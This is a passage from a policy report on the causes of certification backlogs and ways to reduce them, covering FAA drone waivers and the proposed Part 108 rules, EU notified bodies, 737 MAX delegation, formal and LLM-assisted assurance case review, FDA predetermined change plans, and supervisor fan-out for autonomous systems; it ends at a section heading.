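DOT OIG's *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018) found that the FAA had a significant backlog of requests to fly in airspace used by crewed aircraft. The FAA had also rejected 73% of requests for operational waivers, such as those for flights over people or out of sight. The auditors attributed these results to the volume of requests, the difficulty of getting enough information from applicants, and poor communication, especially about why the FAA had turned a request down.

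The airspace backlog supports the bottleneck claim better than the rejections do. More reviewers could have cleared the backlog sooner, but they could not have approved a safe flight plan that the applicant never described. The FAA's *Get Your Drone Business Flying* (2019) reports that the vast majority of applications submitted between January 2018 and April 2019 were two sentences or less. A reviewer cannot assess the safety of a flight if the applicant writes only "I want to inspect power lines and will be careful."

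Applicants were only partly to blame for this. For *FAA Should Improve Its Approach to Integrating Drones* (2023), GAO, Congress's audit agency, interviewed 15 industry organisations. More than half said the FAA had not made clear what it looked for in requests for advanced operations. Some described long reviews and conflicting information from different FAA offices. FAA officials agreed that the process was complex. The FAA later produced a video and a list of guiding questions for applicants, but GAO noted in a follow-up that the FAA had still not explained how its offices divide up a review.

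Poor explanations add to reviewers' workload. An applicant who does not know why the FAA refused a request may send another with the same fault. In *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI*, certification specialist Charlton Evans describes generic feedback and several rounds of correspondence. The FAA has since become more specific about what it wants, at least for a type of waiver it introduced in April 2026 under Section 927 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. It asks applicants for eight items, including an operations manual, a flight history and a safety risk analysis, and warns in its guidance that it may return incomplete requests, which will prolong processing.

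#### What the approval counts can and cannot show

The FAA approved 809 Part 107 waivers in 2024, up 256% in a year, including 203 for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Michael Robbins, head of the trade association AUVSI, cites these figures in Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, where he argues for a general BVLOS rule. He calls the waiver system an unsustainable bottleneck and points to the labour of reviewing more than 200 BVLOS applications one by one.

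That number understates the work because it includes only approved applications. AUVSI estimates that the approval rate was 9% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. If these rates apply to all Part 107 waivers, the FAA decided roughly 2,500 applications in 2023 and 4,300 in 2024, an increase of about 70%. The FAA may have handled the increase because it had spare capacity, added reviewers or spent less time on each application. The counts do not show which of these happened, and each has very different implications for the bottleneck claim and for safety.

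Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports a far larger official count, with BVLOS approvals rising from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) reports that the FAA had approved just over 1,000 BVLOS waivers by December 2025. The larger count also draws on air carrier certificates and exemptions, and it evidently does not measure separate waiver documents. Treating all 26,870 approvals as full reviews would greatly overestimate the FAA's workload.

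Air carrier certification, which companies need to make paid drone deliveries beyond the operator's sight, has moved slowly. By September 2022, the FAA had received 48 requests from drone operators and issued certificates to four companies, according to GAO. Some of the other 44 requests may not have been waiting for a reviewer, because the applicants may have given up or still been preparing their manuals.

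The queue formula also requires the number of reviewers and the average hours they spend on an application. In related FAA work, a shortage of inspectors makes it difficult to complete all required safety inspections, according to congressional testimony by Behm (2026). The testimony concerned inspectors who oversee airlines, a different job from reviewing waivers, so it makes a shortage of drone reviewers more plausible but does not establish one.

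#### The missing standard for avoiding other aircraft

A pilot who cannot see the drone also cannot look out for helicopters and crop dusters near it, so applicants have to show how they will detect and avoid other aircraft. Most approved waivers rely on ADS-B, which broadcasts an aircraft's position, but some low-flying aircraft don't have to carry it. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can detect those aircraft, though each has drawbacks, such as extra weight.

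The FAA believes a new technology with two-way communication will eventually be needed, but GAO found that the FAA had not set clear roles or technical milestones for developing it. Until there is a standard, reviewers must judge each combination of sensors and location, which takes expert time. A delay caused by the missing standard can therefore look like one caused by a shortage of reviewers.

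The FAA's own trials gave it little experience of the hardest cases. Its BEYOND programme, which began in 2020, recorded 48,383 BVLOS flights in its first phase. Operators flew fewer than 763 of them without a visual observer, a person who watches the sky from the ground, according to Unmanned Airspace's report on the inspector general's audit. The auditors also found that the FAA had recorded one operator's flights as having an observer, although the operator reported flying without one. Extra reviewers would still have lacked good data on flights without an observer.

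The waivers partly support the bottleneck claim. Expert review of individual requests takes a lot of work and has produced a backlog, but many of the rejections had other causes. The FAA can also reduce the need for individual review by writing a general rule. It reports in its concept of operations that the conditions it attaches to complex drone flights have become increasingly similar, which it treats as a cue to write one.

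### What Part 108 would do to the queue

The proposed Part 108 rules are meant to make BVLOS flights routine. They would still require approval but would split it into several decisions, some of which would cover many flights or aircraft at once.

| Approval | Who needs it | What the FAA would do |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Operators of lower-risk flights with limited fleets | Issue it promptly, as the FAA expects |
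| Certificate | Operators with larger fleets or larger, heavier or faster drones | Review the operation thoroughly and provide more oversight |
| Area of flight | Every operator | Approve the boundaries, given the expected number of daily flights |
| Airworthiness acceptance | Manufacturers | Approve a declaration that the aircraft meets industry standards |
| Data service | Companies that help to keep drones apart | Vet, test and approve the service |

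The FAA fact sheet describes the two operating routes and the other decisions, except for the manufacturers' declaration of compliance, which FlightGlobal describes. Permits should take much less review time than waivers, but the FAA would still evaluate proposals to fly several drones at once case by case. The next section discusses how much the FAA can rely on the manufacturers' own testing.

Faster approvals may not reduce reviewers' total workload. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an office receives 200 applications a year and spends 80 hours on each, or 16,000 hours in all. Under new rules, 160 of the applicants need only a permit, which takes five hours to review, while the other 40 still need 80 hours each. The total falls to 4,000 hours. If the easier process attracts four times as many applicants, in the same mix, the total returns to 16,000 hours. The office would then approve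 far more operators with the same staff and the same workload as before.

Delays could be longest when the new system starts. The proposal would end new BVLOS waivers under Part 107, and industry associations complained that it gave existing waiver holders no clear way to transfer, according to DLA Piper. If 1,000 holders applied in the first month and the FAA could process 500 permits a year, the last would wait two years, even if those who applied after the backlog cleared got their permits within days.

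The FAA would also need people to check on the operators it had approved. In 2018 the inspector general found that the agency had inspected few operators with waivers. Badgi warns that routine BVLOS flights without enough inspection capacity could undermine public confidence. The FAA plans to create a specialised inspector workforce for drones, according to its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026).

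#### Why the rule took so long

An FAA committee delivered its recommendations for a BVLOS rule in March 2022. FAA officials then expected to publish a proposal in early 2024, according to a January 2023 GAO report. Congress later set a deadline of September 2024, but the FAA did not publish the proposal until August 2025, 41 months after the recommendations. Writing aviation rules also takes experts, so a shortage of them may have contributed to this part of the delay, but there is no staffing data here to test that.

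The later delays are easier to explain. The public had 60 days to comment, and more than half of the comments concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones. The FAA reopened comments on this and related subjects until 11 February 2026, ten days after an executive order's target date for the final rule. FedScoop reported in July 2026 that the government shutdown and the transport secretary's caution about technology added to the delay, and that his department resisted industry pressure to publish sooner.

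The draft reached the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, on 10 July. It was still under review when AVweb reported on the approaching December deadline. Unmanned Aerial Online (2026) noted in September that the FAA continued to issue BVLOS waivers case by case. Applicants were therefore queuing for individual review largely because a political and legal process had not yet produced the rule that would replace it.

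### European notified bodies

In the European Union, many medical devices need a certificate from a notified body. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated to check products against EU law. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, set stricter requirements and brought more software under outside review. It also required manufacturers to obtain new certificates for devices already certified under the old law.

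Notified bodies could not keep up with applications under the new regulation. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. The difference of 6,130 is not a measure of the backlog, because some of those applications were recent or incomplete. But many of the old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, and hospitals risked losing devices they had used safely for years. In March 2023 the EU extended the transition to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others.

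The law that granted the extension gives two reasons for it: the overall capacity of notified bodies was insufficient, even though their number had steadily increased, and many manufacturers, especially smaller ones, were not ready to demonstrate compliance. Certifying organisations also had to wait for their own approval. Until the authorities had assessed and designated an organisation, it could not issue certificates under the new regulation, no matter how many qualified reviewers it employed.

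This case supports the bottleneck claim best of those considered here. Legislators identified a lack of review capacity and changed the law because of it. Poor applications made the problem worse, but so many certificates had to be replaced at once that reviewers would have been under pressure even if the applications had been complete.

The EU AI Act is a seemingly similar case that supports the claim less strongly. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already need outside assessment. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A central reason was that the technical standards were late, so developers did not know in enough detail what they had to demonstrate.

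Notified bodies could not have been the main obstacle for most of the systems affected by the first date. Developers of hiring or credit software can generally assess their own systems under the Act. Outside assessment matters more for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, where the AI requirements will add work for notified bodies that are already busy. Those bodies could still run short of capacity by 2028, particularly if few of their reviewers understand machine learning.

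### Exemptions for driverless vehicles

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. A driverless car with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors can meet those standards without federal approval of its driving software, although a state may require a permit. A manufacturer needs an exemption to leave out equipment the standards require, such as a brake pedal.

Nuro, a maker of delivery robots, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption in October 2018. Its vehicle had no seats, so it had little use for exterior mirrors or a conventional windscreen. NHTSA invited public comments in March 2019 and granted the exemption in February 2020, 16 months after the request. General Motors had applied in January 2018 for a car without a steering wheel, but withdrew its request in 2020 without receiving a decision.

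A queueing model is of little use here because there were so few petitions. NHTSA had to decide whether a vehicle without the usual equipment would be as safe as one with it, under standards that assumed a human driver. It also had to publish the petition and consider comments. A small office can lack the right specialists even when it has only two petitions to review, but nothing in the case record favors a specialist shortage over missing standards and legal process as the cause of the delay. In June 2025 NHTSA announced that it would simplify the process and aim to decide in months rather than years.

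Neither faster decisions nor more engineers at NHTSA would raise the limit on the number of exempted vehicles, because Congress sets it by law. The law under which Nuro applied allows a manufacturer 2,500 exempted vehicles in any 12 months, and NHTSA allowed Nuro 5,000 over two years. In 2017 the House voted to raise the limit in stages to 100,000, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

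The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review of certain autonomous weapons before formal development and another before fielding. Three officials must approve each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

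These officials have very little time, and the department cannot hire more of them. Each application also needs approval from all three, so it has to wait for the slowest, whereas in a pooled queue it would go to whichever reviewer was free. If each official has an independent 50% chance of deciding within a month, the chance that all three do so is 12.5%.

However, the directive limits the number of reviews by exempting several classes of weapon, including some that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks under human supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. No one can tell whether senior officials are holding up development unless the department discloses how many weapons it has reviewed and how long each decision took, so for now this case neither supports nor undermines the bottleneck claim. A slow decision might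 also be deliberate, because the review is meant to have senior people consider whether the weapon should exist.

### The coming demand for AI auditors

New laws are creating a similar need for people who can examine frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. The number of auditors needed under such a law depends on how many developers it covers, how long each audit takes and whether one audit can cover several models.

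The outside reviews described in the previous section give a rough range for the labor an audit takes. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, and Apollo Research's work at OpenAI could take up to 24. If a law covered ten developers and each needed one audit a year, the audits would occupy between about three and 20 people full time. If each developer released six models a year and every release needed its own audit, they would occupy 20 to 120 people.

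These numbers are small compared with the staff of an accounting firm, but few people may be able to do the work. An auditor has to understand how developers train and test models and be independent enough to report bad findings. Many people with the technical knowledge work for the developers or might want to. If Apollo's team of six spends four months with one developer, it can complete only three audits a year. If annual deadlines all fall in the same month, there could be too few auditors in the busy season even if there are enough on average.

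There is no reliable count of qualified auditors, and no generally accepted qualification for counting them. OpenAI found four outside organisations to assess its work in November 2026, so some capacity exists, but this doesn't establish whether those organisations could take on nine more developers or whether others could do work of the same quality.

The supply of auditors also depends on what they have to decide. Checking that a developer ran the tests it promised is a limited task, and accountants or security auditors could learn parts of it. Judging whether those tests are good enough to rule out serious harm requires scarcer expertise and, as the DeepMind review found, involves undefined terms. Lawmakers could make the first kind of audit compulsory and soon have plenty of auditors. Rising fees and late audits would be signs of a shortage of auditors for the second kind, but the shortage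 could stay hidden if developers hired less qualified auditors who finished on time.

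## Reducing the load on certifiers

An agency with too few reviewers can try to reduce the number of judgements it has to make. It can let an applicant's employees make some of them, accept evidence that a machine has checked, reuse an earlier approval, or approve a series of changes in advance.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has long relied on people outside the agency to judge aircraft designs. GAO estimated in 2004 that these designees carried out more than 90% of the agency's certification activities. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which the FAA created in 2005, a manufacturer can run a unit of its own employees who act for the agency. For a new airliner, the process works roughly like this:

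1. The manufacturer writes a certification plan for each system, such as the flight controls, explaining how it will show compliance.
2. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate.
3. On a delegated plan, a member of the company's unit examines the tests and analyses and makes the finding of compliance on the FAA's behalf.
4. The FAA supervises the unit and decides whether to approve the whole design.

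People still have to make all the same judgements, but the finding in step 3 moves to someone who is paid by the applicant and may know the system better than any FAA engineer. This saves the FAA a great deal of work. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had a little over 40 staff.

The Lion Air crash in October 2018 and a second 737 MAX crash in March 2019 killed 346 people and led to several official inquiries. On both flights, a flight control function called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, pushed the nose down.

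The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 and 2021 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had meanwhile redesigned MCAS to act at low speeds and to move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. It did not send the FAA any certification documents that described the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

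The House transportation committee's final report (2020) focused on the divided loyalties of Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. At least four of the authorized employees knew of the session, but the committee found no evidence that the FAA ever heard of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized employees who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure.

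A review team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The team thought the staff would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had known the details.

Ending delegation would have dealt with the pressure on Boeing's employees but would not have given the FAA the information it was missing. The FAA made the decision on pilot training itself, and that decision went wrong too. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for it, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary had defended delegation in January 2020 and recommended keeping it. None of these inquiries compared how often delegated findings and the FAA's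 own findings turn out to be wrong, so they don't show how much safety is lost by reducing the FAA's workload this way.

Congress tightened the system with a law passed in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a company's unit and assign advisers to them. It may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. Managers who interfere with unit members face penalties. These duties use up some of the hours that delegation saved, and the law hasn't removed the conflict of interest. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the same law found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation less likely but still possible. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency issuing them in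 alternate weeks.

Under the proposed Part 108 rules for drones, the FAA would rely on manufacturers even more, basing its airworthiness acceptance on their own tests and declarations of compliance. The agency has used similar declarations for light-sport aeroplanes since 2004. In 2012 it reported that most of the manufacturers it had assessed could not fully substantiate their declarations. Relying on manufacturers' tests can save review time, but the FAA would need enough inspectors to check a sample of the records behind the declarations.

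### Formal proof and the ARCOS tools

A formal proof changes what the certifier has to judge. Suppose a delivery drone must never release a parcel from above five metres. If engineers rely on test flights, the certifier has to decide whether they flew enough of them. They can instead use a model checker, a program that explores every possible execution of a mathematical model of the software. If no execution releases a parcel from above five metres, the certifier no longer has to worry about untested sequences of commands.

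The certifier must still decide whether five metres is the right limit and whether the model matches the drone. If the height sensor reads four metres when the drone is at 40 metres, the software will drop the parcel and the proof will still be valid. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out that no finite model can capture the real world accurately. Engineers have to simplify it, and the simplification is likely to be wrong in some way.

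DARPA's ARCOS programme, which aims to automate the assessment of evidence, paid for tools for several stages of the work. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes one that produces evidence while engineers design the software. Engineers first analyse the requirements and break them into contracts for individual components. The tools then analyse the code, both with and without running it, and store the results in a shared knowledge base that records what each item is and how it relates to the others. A certifier who wants to know which tests cover a requirement could query the knowledge base instead of tracing identifiers through several documents.

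Another ARCOS tool suite, CLARISSA, checks the argument. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), it extracts the objects, properties and environment from each statement in a safety case, turns them into logical rules and draws inferences from them. In the drone camera case from the section on reviewing evidence, such a tool might flag a claim about suburban gardens that rested on tests in an indoor hall. It could not determine whether ten standing adults adequately represent the people a drone will meet.

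The idea is older than ARCOS. In *Resolute*, Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014) generated assurance cases (a category that includes safety cases) from a model of the system's design, a set of logical rules and the results of other formal analyses. When the design changes, engineers can regenerate the case instead of searching it for outdated statements. But an error in a rule will produce a faulty argument each time the case is generated.

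ARCOS has produced working tools, but public accounts of them do not include measured savings. GE Research (2022), one of the contractors, estimated that recertifying modest code changes can take up to $5 million and a year's work. It gave this figure when announcing its project, so the figure describes the problem, not the tools' results. Defence reporter Jen Judson wrote that DARPA official Benjamin Bishop later called the technology viable, but still wanted to know whether the whole department could adopt it and whether people without PhDs could use it. Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* announces public access to the programme's simulators, verification tools and design studios. Neither Bishop's remarks nor the announcement gives the hours certifiers saved or the faults they missed.

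### Language models as drafters and reviewers

Language models can work from ordinary documents, without the formal models that many ARCOS tools need. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draft security cases for a wildfire monitoring system under the EU Cyber Resilience Act. The model searched the manufacturer's documents, refined its searches and wrote 70 cases covering seven requirements. It gave no source for 49 of the 356 items of evidence (13.8%).

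Ikhwantri and colleagues treat the missing sources as useful signs of gaps in the documentation. The model linked a source for each of the other 307 items, but that source may not support the claim, so the figure is not an error rate.

They also trained a smaller model to check whether one statement supports another, and tested it on 24 pairs of statements from an outside auditor's records. It classified 21 of them (88%) correctly, though with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 96%. The product's owner, a co-author of the paper, then reviewed a set of the checker's verdicts and considered only 42% of them technically correct, or 50% for a version that read longer chains of reasoning. The owner could also answer "unsure", so the rest were not all rejections, but the results give little reason to let the checker work alone.

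This trial concerns the applicant's workload. The Act lets the manufacturer assess this product without an outside body, so no official certifier would save any time. Where outside review is required, certifiers would benefit only if the drafts made applications clearer or more complete.

*LLMs as Judges* reports a trial in which four language models acted as reviewers of four assurance cases, with between 24 and 76 elements each. Each model reviewed every case against four criteria, using three styles of prompt and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews. The models barely agreed in their scores. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

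A human assessor rated the models' reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The best combination of model and prompt averaged 1.95. The models were best at finding formal faults, such as two claims with the same label, but they reliably found only about half of the duplicates, whereas a few lines of ordinary code could find them all.

In a case for a drug infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the claim "overinfusion is mitigated" as unsupported. Gemini 2.0 Flash did too, but it also flagged the claim about underinfusion, for which the case did give evidence. It apparently confused the two claims because they had the same label. The models also flagged references to outside documents only because they had not been given those documents.

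The four cases had no agreed list of real faults, so the trial could not measure detection or false-alarm rates. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and current ones may well do better.

Omissions are a problem for any model that summarises evidence. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) concludes that they can be found only by comparing the output with the source material by hand. Checking the whole file this way saves a certifier no reading.

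Asking a model for doubts about an argument carries less risk, because engineers treat its output as questions to consider. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) argues that a model's mistakes then create false doubt instead of false confidence. In his group's study of 171 generated doubts, three reviewers found about 5% beyond repair, for example because they were incoherent. About 52% explained concretely what was wrong, where and why. In a separate study, eight practitioners added about 32% of the generated doubts to their cases. About 23% of the doubts there came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model.

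These results suggest that models can make reviews more thorough, but not necessarily shorter. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of 100 generated doubts and rejects 68, the rejected doubts alone take more than five and a half hours.

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, NASA, 2025) surveys 14 earlier works, eight of which describe a test of effectiveness. In one test, a model fully matched more than half of the doubts people had raised about 58 propositions concerning the Large Hadron Collider. But the tests used published examples that the models might have seen in training and that were far smaller than real safety arguments. Graydon and Lehman conclude that nobody has shown the tools to be effective, and that supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, with its own unknown error rate. They also suggest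 comparing the tools with a cheaper alternative, such as giving people a checklist of common doubts.

### Reuse and modular approval

Modular approval would let certifiers examine a component's internals once and then check, for each new system, only whether the approval's conditions hold.

Several industries already assess some components separately from the systems that use them. An FAA technical standard order authorisation covers the design of an instrument, but installing it in an aircraft needs separate approval. FAA guidance from 2004 lets developers reuse evidence for a software component on another aircraft. The car industry's ISO 26262 standard has rules for a "safety element out of context", meaning a part that engineers develop before they know which vehicle it will go in.

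An unchanged part may need a fresh review when it is reused, because its failure could do more harm in the new system. For example, a navigation module that helps an aerial survey crew follow straight lines needs only Level C evidence under DO-178C if its failure could have at most a major effect. If another manufacturer uses the module to guide automatic landings, a failure could be catastrophic. The original evidence, even if correct, would not be enough, because Level A requires 25 more independent checks.

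The new system may also lack safeguards that protected the part in the old one. Boeing had used an earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker, where it compared readings from two sensors, but the version on the 737 MAX relied on only one. Experience with the tanker therefore could not show that the airliner's version would cope with a sensor failure.

Parts that share a processor, a power supply or a radio frequency can also interfere with one another, so a part that works well alone may not work properly when another is busy. A system with ten parts has 45 pairs that could interact, and a system with 20 has 190. Engineers can rule out most of these interactions by keeping parts separate, but the certifier has to be satisfied that the separation works.

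Learned components are particularly hard to reuse, because nobody can list all the conditions they depend on. A neural network that recognises people in images from a drone's camera might miss them when another manufacturer mounts the same camera at a steeper angle. Its developers could not have written that angle into the approval if they did not know the network depended on it.

When an approved system changes, certifiers also have to determine how much of the old review is still valid. According to Viger, an assurance case can contain thousands of connected statements, and a local change to the system may affect distant parts of the case. His group asked language models to identify the affected statements. In preliminary tests, the models did this well only for tightly constrained updates, such as corrections of typing errors. Missing an affected statement is dangerous because nobody will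 review it again.

### Changes approved in advance

Developers of medical software often want to update it, and a significant change to an authorised device ordinarily needs a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can instead approve a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices two years later. The process has six steps:

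1. The developer describes the specific changes it intends to make.
2. It writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing each change and releasing it, including the results that a change must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and in combination.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device, and can ask the developer to narrow it or make the tests stricter.
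5. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the developer can release any covered change that passes the tests. It keeps records but does not submit a new application.
6. If a change fails the tests, the developer cannot release it under the plan. If a significant change is outside the plan, the developer has to apply again.

Suppose a program examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor, which patients need a referral for diabetic eye disease. Its plan covers retraining on new images and support for new cameras. Each new version must detect at least 90% of cases in fresh photographs from three clinics and perform no worse than the version that the FDA first authorised. A version for a new camera detects 93% and matches the original on the other measures, so the developer releases it. A retrained version detects only 88%, so the developer has to fix it before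 releasing it. Detecting glaucoma as well would be a new medical purpose and would need a new application.

The effect on the FDA's workload could be substantial. If a developer makes 12 updates a year and each takes 40 hours to review, the load is 480 hours. If the FDA spends 120 hours reviewing a plan that covers ten of the updates, it has only two left to review individually:

120 + (2 × 40) = 200 hours

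The plan saves the FDA 280 hours, or 58%. If it remains suitable in the second year, the load falls to 80 hours. But the plan saves time only if it covers more than three updates. If only two of the 12 fit it, the FDA spends 120 + (10 × 40) = 520 hours, more than it would without a plan.

The comparison may overstate the hours the plan saves the FDA, because a developer without a plan might not submit 12 updates. It could combine several into a single application or leave the software unchanged. The plan's main benefit would then be that patients get improved software sooner.

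The FDA judges the test that each change must pass rather than the result of each change, so a weak test can let through a series of bad updates. If the plan compared each version only with the previous one and tolerated a loss of one percentage point, ten updates could reduce detection by ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original prevents this. Harmful updates can also pass by chance. If each has a 5% probability of passing, the probability that at least one of ten passes is 40%. The developer runs the tests, so the FDA depends on the developer's honesty and competence, as the FAA does with Boeing's unit.

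The method suits changes that a developer can describe in advance. It would be harder to use for a frontier AI model, because developers can't list all the abilities that further training may produce.

### Certification that continues in operation

If developers keep revising safety cases while their systems are in service, as Smith expects, certifiers need to know when to look at a case again. UL 4600 already calls for developers to track safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold.

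A certifier might accept a drone on the claim that no more than one flight in 10,000 ends in an unplanned landing. At 600 flights a day, an operator makes 18,000 flights in 30 days. If the rate is exactly at the limit, the operator can expect 1.8 unplanned landings in that time. Six or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so six could trigger a review.

This method may add to the certifier's workload. If 200 such fleets all operated exactly at the limit, monthly checks would produce about 25 false alarms a year. If each took 40 hours to investigate, that would add 1,000 hours of work a year. Safer fleets would cause fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce the number further but delay the discovery of real problems.

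A system could do some of this monitoring itself. Fisher and colleagues use the term "self-certification" for a system assessing whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator certified it. They do not expect the system to renew its own certificate. It would need a model of its own components and a safety model drawn from the original certification, and monitors would compare the two while it runs.

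In one example, a drone must send its flight status to the ground at least once a second. Its health monitoring finds damage to the antenna and updates the drone's model of itself. A monitor then detects that the drone can no longer meet the requirement and alerts the drone's decision-making program. The program might continue the flight if the antenna can still send but not receive, or it might find another way to communicate. If neither is possible, the drone may have to make an emergency landing.

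Here the system decides whether the certificate still covers its current condition. Otherwise, a person might have to ground the drone and inspect it. Fisher and colleagues present an architecture but no measured results, so there is no estimate of how many inspections it would avoid. Engineers would also have to write the first monitors by hand, because automatically extracting the safety limits from long, informal documents would be very difficult.

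Many people would object that a system should not assess its own fitness. The fault that makes it dangerous may also cause it to assess itself as healthy. It is easy to detect a sensor that reports ten times a second instead of 20, but harder to catch one that sends wrong values at the right rate, as the Lion Air crash showed. A system also can't be the independent body that normally makes certification decisions.

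Keeping the monitor separate and simple partly answers this objection. Fisher and colleagues note that engineers can often verify a monitor more easily than the whole system. The monitor could also use its own sensors, so that one failure would not affect both. The objection is much stronger against letting a system extend its permission than against letting it stop. A drone that wrongly registers as unfit to fly may cause a delay or an unnecessary landing. If it could approve its own operation in a storm it had never been tested for, the certifier's limits would do little to restrict it.

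### Clerical work and judgement

These methods affect the two kinds of work differently:

| Method | Clerical work | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Moves to the company | Moves to the company, while the agency judges what to delegate and to whom |
| Formal proof | Falls where a proof replaces test records | Questions about test coverage disappear; questions about the requirement and the model remain |
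| Evidence tools and language models | Finding, matching and drafting take less time | Remains, and checking the output adds more |
| Modular approval | Falls for each reuse | One review of the component serves many systems, but each needs a review of the fit |
| Pre-agreed changes | Fewer applications | One review of the test replaces many reviews of results |
| Monitoring in operation | Software collects the data | Each alarm may need a new judgement |

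Graydon and Lehman argue that thinking takes the most effort in an assurance argument and that automation can't remove it. They doubt that saving some typing is worth a risk to safety. In a busy office, though, even a small clerical saving can greatly shorten the queue. The reviewer in the previous section handled 18 applications a year at 80 hours each, with a mean wait of 720 hours. If tools cut eight hours of clerical work from each application, the same formula gives a wait of about 307 hours. If checking the tools' output then adds ten hours per application, the wait rises to about 976 hours.

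Clerical work can also help a reviewer think. Someone who traces requirements to tests by hand learns how the system fits together and may notice a test that makes no sense. A tool that supplies the finished links removes that opportunity. Graydon and Lehman warn that automation could make the necessary thinking harder to do well and more tempting to cut short, and they call for experiments on how people perform with these tools.

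## Deciding how many systems one person can supervise

Once an operator has approval for its systems, it has to decide how many people should supervise them on each shift. Systems wait for help if there are too few supervisors, but having too many loses much of the saving the operator hoped to get from autonomy. Robotics researchers use a simple formula to estimate the fan-out, which is the number of systems one supervisor can handle at an acceptable level of performance.

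### Neglect time and interaction time

The formula uses neglect time (NT), which is how long a system runs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the supervisor then needs to get it running acceptably again. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time.

Take a delivery drone that flies on its own for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention. While it flies alone, the supervisor has time to give one minute each to ten other drones. Counting the first drone as well,

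fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1 = 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11

If engineers double the neglect time to 20 minutes, the fan-out rises to 21. Halving the interaction time to 30 seconds instead has the same effect, so a clearer screen can raise the fan-out as much as a more capable drone. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) therefore treat the robot's autonomy and the design of its interface together in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. A remote driver who steers a car continuously can't neglect it, so the neglect time is zero and the fan-out is 1.

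The number of systems one person can supervise also depends on what performance the operator counts as acceptable. A drone allowed to drift 50 metres off course before someone must correct it has a longer neglect time than the same drone with a five-metre limit.

Eleven is an upper limit, because the supervisor would have to be busy all the time and each drone would have to need help exactly when the supervisor finished with the previous one. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) object in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the formula assumes this orderly switching and ignores false alarms. If false alarms from each drone take another half minute per cycle, the effective interaction time rises to 1.5 minutes and the fan-out drops to 7.

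Interaction time is also hard to measure, because a supervisor may study a drone's situation for some time before touching the controls. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure how many robots a person can use before another one adds little to the result, and how long each robot stays active. They then use a version of the equation to calculate the interaction effort from these two measurements.

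### Adding the time that systems spend waiting

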